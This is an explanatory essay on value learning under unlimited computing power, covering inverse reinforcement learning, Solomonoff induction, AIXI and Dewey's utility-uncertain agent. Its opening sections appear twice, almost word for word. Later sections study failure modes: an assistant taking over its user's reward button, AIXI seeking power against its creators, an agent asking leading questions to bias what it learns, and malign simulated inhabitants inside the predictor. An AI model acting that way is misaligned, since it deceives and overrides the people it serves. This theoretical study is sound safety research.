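# Learning human values with unlimited computing power: what the idealisation shows and how it can guide real systems

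## What does it mean to learn human values with unlimited computing power?

Value learning is a family of proposals in AI safety in which a machine infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, speech or ratings. Researchers usually propose this because writing down everything people want by hand looks hopeless. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) judges human values too complex to program explicitly, and so sees learning as the best hope of getting a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, to share them. Some theorists ask whether a machine could learn what people value if it had unlimited computing power, and perhaps unlimited data too. Such a machine, which nobody could build, is called an idealised learner.

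A simple example illustrates the terms reward function, utility function, policy and planner. Ruth sets her alarm for 6:30, presses snooze when it rings, and misses her bus. A reward function gives a number to each step of her morning, say +1 for the extra nine minutes in bed and −5 for the missed bus. A utility function gives a single number to a whole outcome or history, here −4 for a morning with a snooze and 0 for a morning without one. Her policy is the complete rule for what she does after any sequence of observations, including what she would do if the alarm rang at four or if she smelled smoke. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner that adds up the rewards for the whole morning produces a policy of getting up, because 0 is higher than −4, while one that considers only the next step produces a policy of snoozing for the +1.

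Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that could explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) observe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that most methods assume the person acts optimally, or optimally with some random noise. An assistant that makes this assumption and sees Ruth snooze every day will conclude that she hardly minds missing the bus, and that missing it has a reward of perhaps −0.5 for her. This may be right, but Ruth would behave in exactly the same way if she were short-sighted and minded a great deal about missing the bus.

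In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range in how much of a person's values a machine might learn. A narrow learner picks up the subgoals Ruth is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct slips that she would recognise as slips, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of her deeper values. An ambitious learner works out her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if she died tomorrow. Its plans for the next few years might look nothing like hers. It also has to answer questions that people have no ready answers to, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against that of others, or how to compare futures containing different numbers of people (population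 ethics). Christiano doubts that "what I want" has a single definite meaning in many of these cases.

Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, but a perfect imitator would copy a person's mistakes, such as missing the bus. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah explains that imitation can at best match human performance, while ambitious value learning looks for a utility function that a more capable system could optimise to do better than people do for themselves. Christiano thinks the narrow approach can go further than it first appears to, since a machine could learn that its user wants to stay in control of her machines, or to understand her own wants better, and could then use all its abilities to help her do so. He also holds that simple models of human error have been good enough so far in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally.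 Ambitious value learning remains puzzling even with unlimited computing power.

### Defining the behaviour and computing it

Shah presents ambitious value learning as a possible answer to what he calls the specification problem, which is *defining* the behaviour we would want from an AI system. He regards computing that behaviour as the full problem of AI safety. For the definition alone, he allows "hopelessly impractical schemes" as long as they would let us compute the behaviour in theory, even if this required infinite computing power or asking a human arbitrarily many questions.

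The problem of finding the shortest round trip through fifty towns shows why it is reasonable to assume unlimited computing power. A computer could list every order in which a traveller could visit the towns, add up the distances, and keep the smallest total. There are about 3 × 10<sup>62</sup> distinct round trips, so nobody will ever run this procedure, but it completely defines "the shortest trip". A faster computer would not help find "the best trip", because there is nothing to calculate until someone specifies what makes a trip good. A scheme for learning values can likewise be too slow to run, or it can fail to define what it should learn. If we required practicality from the start, we would reject both kinds of scheme without distinguishing between them.

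Impracticality still counts against a definition, and Shah prefers definitions that look as though they might be implemented efficiently. He also assumes, without defending the assumption, that the AI system maximises the expected value of an explicit utility function. He thinks a good utility function would make such a system safe only if computing power and data were unlimited, which would remove practical problems such as the system acting on its utility function before it has finished learning it.

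### Four assumptions that often run together

"Unlimited" can refer to the learner's computing power, to its data, to its ability to predict, or to a convenient separation between the learner and the world. Authors assume different combinations of these, so it is easy to read one author's result as if it relied on another's assumptions.

**Computing.** The learner can finish any calculation it needs. Shah assumes this, as does Christiano, who poses the "easy goal inference problem" for a learner with "no algorithmic limitations". This assumption could describe two different machines. One is an ordinary computer of impossible size, which would solve the fifty-town problem at once. The other is a hypercomputer, which can answer questions that no ordinary computer of any size can answer. A complete program for the first machine is called an unbounded solution, while a bounded solution runs on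 a computer that could exist.

**Data.** More computing does not produce more evidence. An infinitely fast machine could extract everything from two weeks of data on Ruth's mornings, but that data may contain very little about how she would behave in a war. Shah therefore also assumes that one can put a person into an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. He clarified this when a commenter asked whether he meant only real situations. The commenter then objected that a person with a different past is a different person with different values, so the experiments might never yield one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting every simulation from the present person and adding memories without deleting any. He also granted that anyone who takes the objection seriously has good reason to think the search for a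 true human utility function is doomed. I doubt that a minor repair to the data assumption can answer this objection.

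## What does it mean to learn human values with unlimited computing power?

Value learning is a family of proposals in AI safety in which a machine infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, speech or ratings. The usual reason for trying this is that human values seem hopelessly hard to write down by hand. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, judges them too complex to program explicitly, and so sees learning as perhaps the best hope of getting a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, to share them. Some theorists ask whether a machine could learn what people value if it had unlimited computing power, and perhaps unlimited data too. Such a machine, which nobody could build, is called an idealised learner.

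Suppose Ruth sets her alarm for 6:30, presses snooze when it rings, and misses her bus. A reward function gives a number to each step of her morning, say +1 for the extra nine minutes in bed and −5 for the missed bus. A utility function gives a single number to a whole outcome or history, here −4 for a morning with a snooze and 0 for a morning without one. Her policy is the complete rule for what she does after any sequence of observations, including what she would do if the alarm rang at four or if she smelled smoke. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy. Ruth gets up if her planner adds up the rewards for the whole morning, because 0 is more than −4, but she snoozes if it counts only the +1 from the next step.

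Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that could explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) observe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers usually assume the person acts optimally, or optimally with some random noise. On that assumption, an assistant that sees Ruth snooze every day will conclude that she hardly minds missing the bus, and give it a reward of perhaps −0.5. This may be right, but Ruth would behave in exactly the same way if she minded a great deal about the bus and gave too little weight to later consequences.

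In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on the explanatory website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range in how much of a person's values a machine might learn. A narrow learner picks up the subgoals Ruth is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of her deeper values. An ambitious learner works out her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if she died tomorrow. Its plans for the next few years might be completely different from hers. It also needs to answer questions that people have no ready answers to, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against that of others, or how to compare futures containing different numbers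 of people (population ethics). Christiano doubts that "what I want" has a single definite meaning in many of these cases.

Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, but a system that imitated Ruth perfectly would miss the bus as she does. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah explains that imitation can at best match human performance, while ambitious value learning looks for a utility function that a more capable system could optimise to do better than people do for themselves. Christiano thinks the narrow approach goes further than it first appears to, since a machine could learn that its user wants to stay in control of her machines, or to understand her own wants better, and could then use all its abilities to help her do so. He also holds that simple models of human error have been good enough so far in narrow domains where people behave more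 or less rationally. Ambitious value learning remains puzzling even with unlimited computing power.

### Defining the behaviour and computing it

Shah presents ambitious value learning as a possible answer to what he calls the specification problem, which is how to *define* the behaviour we would want from an AI system. He regards actually computing that behaviour as the full problem of AI safety. He allows "hopelessly impractical schemes" for the definition alone, as long as they would let us compute the behaviour in theory, even if this took infinite computing power or arbitrarily many questions to a human.

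The problem of finding the shortest round trip through fifty towns shows why it is reasonable to assume unlimited computing power. In principle, a computer could list every order in which a traveller could visit the towns, add up the distances for each, and keep the smallest total. There are about 3 × 10^62 different round trips, so nobody will ever run this procedure, but it defines exactly what "the shortest trip" means. If the task were instead to find "the best trip", even the fastest computer would have nothing to calculate until someone specified what makes a trip good. A scheme for learning values can likewise fail because it is too slow to run or because it doesn't define what it is meant to learn. If we insisted on practicality from the beginning, we would reject schemes whose only fault is slowness along with those that lack a defined target.

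Shah still prefers definitions that look as though they might have an efficient implementation. He also assumes, without defending it, that the AI system maximises the expected value of an explicit utility function. He thinks that learning a good utility function would be enough for safety only with unlimited computing power and data. Assuming both lets him ignore practical problems, such as a system that acts on its utility function before it has finished learning it.

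### Four assumptions that often run together

"Unlimited" can refer to the learner's computing power, its data, its ability to predict or, more loosely, a convenient separation between the learner and the world. Authors assume different combinations of these, so readers can easily misread one author's result as depending on another's assumptions.

With unlimited computing power, the learner can finish any calculation it needs. Shah and Christiano both assume this, and in Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" the learner has "no algorithmic limitations". Unlimited computing power can mean two different machines. One is an ordinary computer of impossible size, which would solve the fifty-town problem at once. The other is a hypercomputer, which can answer questions that no ordinary computer can, whatever its size. A complete program for the first kind of machine is called an unbounded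 solution, and one that runs on a computer that could exist is called a bounded solution.

More computing does not produce more evidence. An infinitely fast machine can extract everything in a record of two weeks of Ruth's mornings, but that record may contain very little about how she would behave in a war. So Shah also assumes unlimited data. When a commenter asked whether he meant only real situations, he explained that one can put a person into an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. The commenter objected that a person with a different past ends up with different values, so the experiments might never add up to one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting every simulation from the present person and adding memories without deleting any. He also granted that anyone who thinks a different past makes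 a different person has good reason to consider the search for a true human utility function doomed.

Christiano gives the learner the results of all such experiments, as a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. If Ruth made one yes-or-no observation a second, the table would need more than 10^1083 entries to cover a single hour.

Even with unlimited computing power and data, the best possible prediction need not be perfect. The best predictor of a fair coin is wrong half the time. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, johnswentworth (2020) treats computing and data as abundant because both are growing fast. He treats predictive power as readily available too, because with plenty of both we basically know how to get the best predictions that a data set allows. His *Alignment as Translation* supposes that computing and information cost nothing,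 and concludes that software could then have a perfect, microscopically detailed model of the world.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that their learner already has the human's complete policy and a complete description of the environment, so watching the human would give it no further information. They do this to separate uncertainty about what a person will do from uncertainty about what the person wants. For example, a machine could predict with certainty that Ruth will snooze and still have no basis for deciding whether to wake her. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce fairly good predictions of human behaviour anyway, and he is interested in the part of the problem that would remain.

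The remaining assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to a man playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable agent that plans to maximise reward, is of this type. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. If such an agent were Ruth's assistant, she could give it things to observe, but neither she nor a power cut could alter its program.

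Her world could not contain a second AIXI either. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not of that kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world with another AIXI in it therefore falls outside everything the agent considers. Theorems that require the true world to be among the hypotheses then no longer apply. Unlimited computing power does not quite force this wall between agent and world on us. Wyeth and Hutter discuss reflective AIXI, a variant with unbounded computing power that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built so that its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. Neither Shah nor Christiano explicitly sets up a wall, although Shah notes that people often justify his utility-maximising model by pointing to AIXI.

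### Solomonoff induction

When theorists say that prediction is solved in principle, they mostly mean Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Code everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s. Every program that a universal computer can run counts as a hypothesis about where the string comes from, and a program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a string $x$ is the sum over the programs whose output begins with $x$:

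$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer, and the sum counts each program only up to the point where it has printed $x$. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses an equivalent version in which the programs compute probabilities for strings, which allows probabilistic hypotheses like "Ruth snoozes nine mornings in ten". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment.

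An example with two hypotheses shows how this works. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a program that prints 0 forever with one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. Let 0 stand for a morning when Ruth snoozes and 1 for a morning when she gets up, and suppose that the programs are 10 and 16 bits long (real ones would be longer, but only the difference matters). Their weights are then 1/1,024 and 1/65,536, a ratio of 64 to 1. After ten snoozes both programs fit the data perfectly, so the ratio is unchanged and the probability of an eleventh snooze is 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent. The first program is still favoured only because it is shorter. If Ruth gets up on the eleventh morning, that program is ruled out and the other takes all the weight.

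But program length depends on the programming language. In a language where "ten 0s, then 1s" is a basic instruction, the two lengths could swap, and the same ten mornings would make the predictor 98.5 per cent sure that Ruth gets up. The standard reply is that a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one universal language to another. The weights therefore differ by at most a constant factor, and predictors based on different languages almost surely converge as the data grow. They also converge quickly on the truth. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that if someone who knew the real (computable) process would make $E$ errors, the expected number for Solomonoff induction is $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. These results help little when only ten mornings are on record.

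Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. No program on any ordinary computer, however large, can finish with the right answer for $M$, whereas the fifty towns need only a long but finite calculation. Leike and Hutter give a short proof. Suppose a program could compute the predictions. Then we could write a second program that finds, at every step, a bit with probability at most one half and prints it. Say this second program is 500 bits long. Since it is itself one of the programs in the sum, its output must have a weight of at least $2^{-500}$, however long that output gets. But each bit it prints had a probability of at most one half, so its first 501 bits together can weigh at most $2^{-501}$. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute the predictions.

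We can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ for each program of length $\ell$ once it has printed $x$. The total never falls, and it approaches the right value. But a program that has printed nothing useful for a trillion steps may print $x$ on the next, so we can't tell how much further the total will rise. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as the programs run. Leike and Hutter call quantities like this limit computable. We can stop at any time and take the current estimate, which will be close to the true value if we have waited long enough, but we can't tell whether we have.

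Neth identifies a further problem with relying on approximations. Any computable predictor that obeys the laws of probability assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. The argument is much like the earlier one, using a sequence built to contradict the predictor's forecasts. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case there is no guarantee that they will ever agree, however much data they share. So the reply to the worry about programming languages, that the differences eventually disappear, holds for the ideal predictor but may fail for the approximations that could actually be run.

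## Why study a learner that could never be built?

Some researchers study ideal predictors that nobody can run, although these seem a poor foundation for a machine that is meant to learn what Ruth wants. They call their method unbounded analysis. They work out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer before considering how to run anything on a real one. Abram Demski, in a comment on johnswentworth's post about infinite data and computing, names an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the standard reference. Yudkowsky's main example is the history of computer chess.

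### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk, a mechanical figure that seemed to play chess, at an exhibition by the showman Johann Mälzel in Richmond, Virginia. A few weeks later he published an essay on how it worked, as History of Information recounts. He correctly concluded that it concealed a human player, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess. He thought Charles Babbage's calculating machine was possible because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no particular move follows necessarily from the position, and nobody can say in advance what the opponent will do. Poe considered this close to a mathematical proof that the Turk was "regulated by mind".

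A chess position does not dictate the next move, but Poe was wrong to assume that a machine therefore has no way to choose one. *Deep Blue System Overview* reports that Babbage thought about playing chess on his Analytical Engine in the 1840s. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a device that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, but that ending is simple enough for people to write explicit rules for it.

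*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a general method by which a machine could in principle play perfectly. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each ending +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, and then works backwards. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between endings worth +1 and −1, and after the second, between +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower number each time, so the moves are worth −1 and 0, and White should play the second. Repeating this back to the opening position gives perfect play for both sides and shows, before anyone moves, whether the game will be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

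Shannon also estimated how long this would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. In the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (2025), Tsan-sheng Hsu estimates that today's machines are about 10^8 times faster than the one Shannon described, but they would still need more than 10^98 years.

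The same 1950 paper sketches a bounded solution, in which the machine looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. Shannon expected this to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes per move, and the machine might stop searching just after winning a queen and just before losing its own. He therefore proposed following captures and checks until the position settled, and ignoring pointless moves.

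It took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion in a match. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the IBM machine that defeated Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It had 480 specialised chess chips, examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and scored them using about 8,000 features. It also skipped most of the tree of moves, using alpha-beta pruning and other methods. Suppose White has found a move worth at least +1, and the first reply to another move leaves White at −7. The machine can drop that second move without looking at the other replies, because Black can hold White to −7 or worse.

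A rough calculation shows how much these ideas mattered. In three minutes, Deep Blue searched all lines to an average depth of about 12 turns, counting each side's turn separately, and followed selected lines much further. With 30 legal moves a turn, a complete list of positions to a depth of 12 turns would contain about 10^18 entries, which would take about 260 years to search at 126 million a second. So progress over the 47 years came from better ideas as well as faster machines, though Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves and replies.

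Yudkowsky concludes from this history that Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, and Poe did not. Someone who cannot write a program that would solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about the problem, and faster hardware will not help. He thinks people are still confused about alignment, as Poe was about chess, because nobody can write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer.

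Writing an idea as a program is a demanding test of whether it is fully specified. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who believes that a chess machine should choose the move with the most "ideal goodness". The programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, leaves the goodness module until last, and only then finds that nobody has said what it should calculate. In chess, exhaustive search fills this gap because it derives the value of every move from the rules for winning. The corresponding module in a value learner would take in everything about Ruth and return what she wants. *The Plan*, a later research agenda by johnswentworth, includes this among the questions that researchers do not yet know how to frame. The task is to use unlimited computing power and an atom-accurate scan of a person's brain, body and surroundings to calculate the person's values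 in a form that an automated optimiser could use. Christiano's goal inference problem is similar but starts from behaviour.

### Removing a constraint

In 2020, johnswentworth argued for working first on whatever is scarce, because that does most to shape a plan. A driver going from New York to Los Angeles thinks about which roads to take and ignores petrol stations, because they are everywhere. In an electric car, the charging stations might decide the route. He treats computing, data and prediction as abundant, so any problem that more of them would solve can wait. The subproblems to work on now are the ones that would still be hard if all three were unlimited. To find them, he suggests supposing that the part of an AI system that models the world uses something like Solomonoff induction, and asking what would still go wrong.

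In the comments he explains the logic as problem relaxation, which means dropping a constraint, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide to the original. Let $S$ be the set of programs that would solve some problem on a computer of any size, and $B$ the set of programs that a real computer could run in a reasonable time. A practical solution has to belong to both sets, and

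$$S \cap B \subseteq S.$$

Dropping the limit on computing therefore never removes a solution. If $S$ is empty, there is no practical solution either. More usefully, if nobody can name a member of $S$, nobody can name a member of $S \cap B$. So a problem that nobody knows how to solve even with unlimited computing is a good candidate for the hard part, but only a candidate, because an undiscovered solution may still exist.

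MIRI has chosen its research problems in much the same way. *MIRI's Approach* describes looking for what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if we had plenty of computing power and only wanted to give the machine a very simple goal. From these problems, the institute keeps those that few others are working on and that people can study productively with mathematics today. A hard problem could therefore be missing from its list because mathematicians can't yet make progress on it.

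The inference does not work in the other direction, because $S$ can contain a good program while nobody knows how to find one in $B$, as with perfect chess in 1950. The chess example also casts some doubt on the premise that computing power is plentiful. Each extra move by both sides multiplies the number of variations by about 1,000, so a machine 10^8 times faster can look fewer than three moves further ahead by exhaustive search. Growth in computing power alone would never have made the perfect program practical. Treating chess in 1950 as only a matter of computing power would have overlooked the several decades of difficult research that followed.

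Chess may also be too favourable an example, because the practical solution looks so much like the unbounded one. With unlimited computing power, we could sort a pack of cards by going through all 8 × 10^67 possible orders until we found the right one. In practice, people separate the suits and then put each suit in order, and they do not learn this by thinking about the list of all orders. The exhaustive search does define "sorted", but hardly anyone was confused about that. We learn most from an unbounded solution when we are unsure what would count as a solution. That seems to be true of value learning, so studying the unbounded case should be more useful there than in sorting. Researchers still disagree about what this approach has achieved in practice.

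### Approximations and missing concepts

Donald Hobson, commenting on johnswentworth's post, gives a different reason for assuming unlimited computing. He cares less about which parts of the problem are hard than about which parts people can solve without first solving the rest. Algorithms that assume unlimited computing are often easier to find. With unlimited computing, for example, one could train a neural network by trying every combination of its adjustable numbers and keeping the best. A network with 100 such numbers and ten settings for each has 10^100 combinations, so real training uses backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error. Backpropagation is much more practical but was harder to invent. Hobson expects that most algorithms that are both efficient and comprehensible approach some tidy ideal behaviour as computing grows, so the ideal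 is a good place to start looking for approximations.

In *New year, new research agenda post*, Charlie Steiner writes that we could not design a satisfactory value learner even with infinite computing power. Something other than a shortage of computing must therefore be stopping us, and he calls these obstacles conceptual problems. A common symptom is having to stop and ask what we would want some part of the algorithm to do. Someone designing Ruth's assistant would face this kind of question when deciding whether her snoozing shows a preference or a lapse, and a faster processor could not answer it.

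A shortage of data could also stop such a learner, even if its design were sound. Steiner's conclusion is therefore safest if the idealisation also includes unlimited data, and elsewhere in the post he does speak of building a value learner with "infinite resources".

Steiner also disagrees with Hobson about what to do with a solution that needs unlimited computing power. He calls learning human values with infinite computing power "a nice party trick", and expects that simply approximating such a solution would be too slow. He thinks researchers should instead use the idealised case to learn what they want from a value learner, and then design machine learning systems that provide it. Chess supports Hobson, since Deep Blue was recognisably an approximation to exhaustive search, while sorting supports Steiner. We can't tell from these examples whether value learning will be more like chess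 or sorting.

### Why not build something and improve it?

An engineer might prefer to learn from prototypes instead. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* argues that safety and capability have to develop together, and reports from experience that even a primitive working system is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reply agrees that a practical chess program is much easier to write with a real computer to hand, but says that Shannon's theoretical work was still great progress over what Poe knew, and that safety research needs unbounded solutions at its present stage.

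*The Plan* gives a fuller answer, arguing that repeated improvement works only if engineers can recognise an improvement. A company that measures the wrong thing can test endless versions of its website without becoming profitable, and no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders will get anyone to the Moon. Similarly, if the designers of Ruth's assistant count how often she switches it off and adjust it until she stops, they may end up with an assistant that wakes her well or one that has learned never to disturb her, and they can't tell which from the count alone.

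This is a good reason to doubt a particular measure, but a weaker reason to postpone building things. *The Plan* itself treats engineering as central to clearing up confusion, and points out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. Theory and prototypes can proceed together, as long as designers treat a good score as evidence about the prototype and not as proof that they have found the right target.

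### Failures that appear only in the limit

John Maxwell raises a more technical objection in the comments on johnswentworth's post. Some failures do not occur in existing algorithms and are predicted only for algorithms with unlimited computing and data. His example is the "malign universal prior" problem. Some of the programs that Solomonoff induction weighs simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants might deliberately shape their program's output to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction, so it is unclear how much this should worry anyone. Maxwell suspects the answer depends on whether the problem would arise from scaling up any algorithm or is specific to Solomonoff induction.

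johnswentworth calls this a great point and concedes that his post did not emphasise it enough. His reply is that the relaxed problem permits an ideal predictor but does not require one. If a design fails because it uses Solomonoff induction, and another design succeeds by not using it, then the problem is easy even with unlimited computing. A relaxed problem that looks harder than the original is a sign that someone has made a mistake, because every solution to the original is still available. A failure belongs on the list of hard problems only if no known design avoids it.

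The reply is sound, but it makes the original test less conclusive. Imagining a perfect predictor and asking what goes wrong identifies possible problems, but someone must still check whether a different design would avoid each one. Other parts of an idealisation need the same caution. If a scheme fails under Shah's assumption of a utility-maximising system, the maximiser may be the cause, and having unlimited computing power doesn't require anyone to build one.

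Part of Maxwell's worry may still hold. Suppose a program can avoid some failure only by leaving most of the available computing power unused. The relaxed problem would then count as easy, since a program does not have to use all of it. But developers who want the most capable system they can get would still run into the failure as their computing power grew.

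## How would an ideal Bayesian learner infer values and act on them?

Solomonoff induction predicts observations but does not choose actions. AIXI combines it with planning. At each step $t$ the agent acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. AIXI follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t r_t\right]$$

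The inner sum adds up the rewards over the agent's whole life. The discount factors $\gamma_t$ are fixed weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, which keep the total finite. $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the average of this sum if the agent follows the policy $\pi$ in the environment $\nu$. The outer sum runs over every environment that a computer can approximate from below. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the highest total.

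The formula has no separate term for learning. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so the best policy already uses whatever the agent will have observed. Suppose an assistant earns 1 each morning for waking Ruth with a chime, and has two hypotheses about the radio. In one the radio earns 0, and in the other, whose program is two bits longer, it earns 2, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. For a single morning the radio has an expected reward of only 0.4, so the assistant should use the chime. Over ten mornings without discounting, the chime earns 10. Trying the radio once and then keeping whichever is better earns 9 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, which averages 11.2, so the assistant should try the radio. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI explores in this way without any bonus for novelty, and stops exploring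 when it is certain enough about its environment.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in any particular one. The known approximations to AIXI remain impractical.

### Reward and value

AIXI is uncertain about which actions lead to reward, but not about whether reward is worth having. Suppose AIXI is Ruth's assistant, and she presses a button that gives it a reward of 1 after every good morning. In ordinary weeks, giving her good mornings and getting the button pressed require the same actions. But if the assistant could press the button itself once a second, it would receive a reward of 86,400 a day, and it would choose this plan if it expected the plan to work. More data about Ruth and the button would not solve the problem. It would help the assistant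 predict when she presses the button and take the button over.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, concludes that very intelligent reinforcement learners would often work at cross-purposes to us, because their goal is to maximise reward and ours is not. He proposes an agent that has no reward signal and is uncertain about its utility function instead. We can write its rule for choosing an action as

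$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history so far, and $h$ is a complete history that might follow if the agent takes action $a$. $P(h \mid h_{<t}, a)$ is the agent's prediction, which Solomonoff induction could supply. The sum on the right adds up the values that the candidate utility functions $U$ assign to $h$, each weighted by the probability of $U$ given all of $h$. The assistant now gains nothing by taking over Ruth's button unless some probable utility function assigns a high value to a history in which it does so.

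$P(U \mid h)$, the rule that links evidence to utility functions, is still unexplained. Dewey writes in his abstract that the agent can learn any initially unknown utility function, as long as we tell it what counts as evidence about that function. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Ruth prefers the extra sleep and that she prefers to catch the bus. Under one rule, she would snooze on 90 per cent of mornings if she prefers sleep and on 10 per cent if she prefers the bus. After a single snooze, the probability that she prefers sleep rises to 0.9, and after ten it is practically certain that she does. Under another rule, half-asleep people snooze on 90 per cent of mornings whatever they prefer, so the probability stays at 0.5 however often she snoozes.

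After ten snoozes, both rules predict a 90 per cent chance of another one, so further mornings will not show which rule is right. If the assistant predicts the weather badly, it will be able to see the mistake by observing later weather. But it never observes Ruth's utility function, so nothing it observes directly contradicts a bad rule for inferring that function.

The history also includes the agent's own actions, so a careless rule lets the agent influence what it learns. Suppose the assistant can achieve a utility of 10 if Ruth wants a quiet day and only 2 if she wants a productive one, and gets nothing for a day of the wrong kind. If it asks her neutrally, she is equally likely to give either answer, so the expected utility is 6. If it asks a leading question, she will always say "quiet", and under a rule that treats her answer as true, the expected utility is 10. The assistant will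 therefore ask the leading question. A better rule leaves the probabilities at one half, because she would have said "quiet" whatever she wanted. The leading question then has an expected utility of only 5, so the neutral one is better. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent have this problem, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

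### AIXI with other utility functions

AIXI can also do without rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that scores a whole history of actions and percepts. The sum on the right of Dewey's formula is a function of the history, so we could use it as $u$. Wyeth and Hutter's phrase "value under ignorance" refers to ignorance about what the agent will observe, and they take the utility function as given.

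The difficulty comes from hypotheses that stop making predictions. Some programs in AIXI's mixture produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of the continuations may add up to less than 1. Suppose a history can continue in two ways, with utilities of 10 and 2, and the mixture gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The expected utility then depends on how we interpret the missing 0.2.

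The usual interpretation of the missing 0.2 is that the history may end there, meaning that the agent dies. We then need a utility for the shortened history. If it is 0, the expected utility is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 5.6$. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. They suggest treating it as ignorance, so the 0.2 could be split between the two continuations in any proportion. This gives a set of possible probability distributions, called a credal set.

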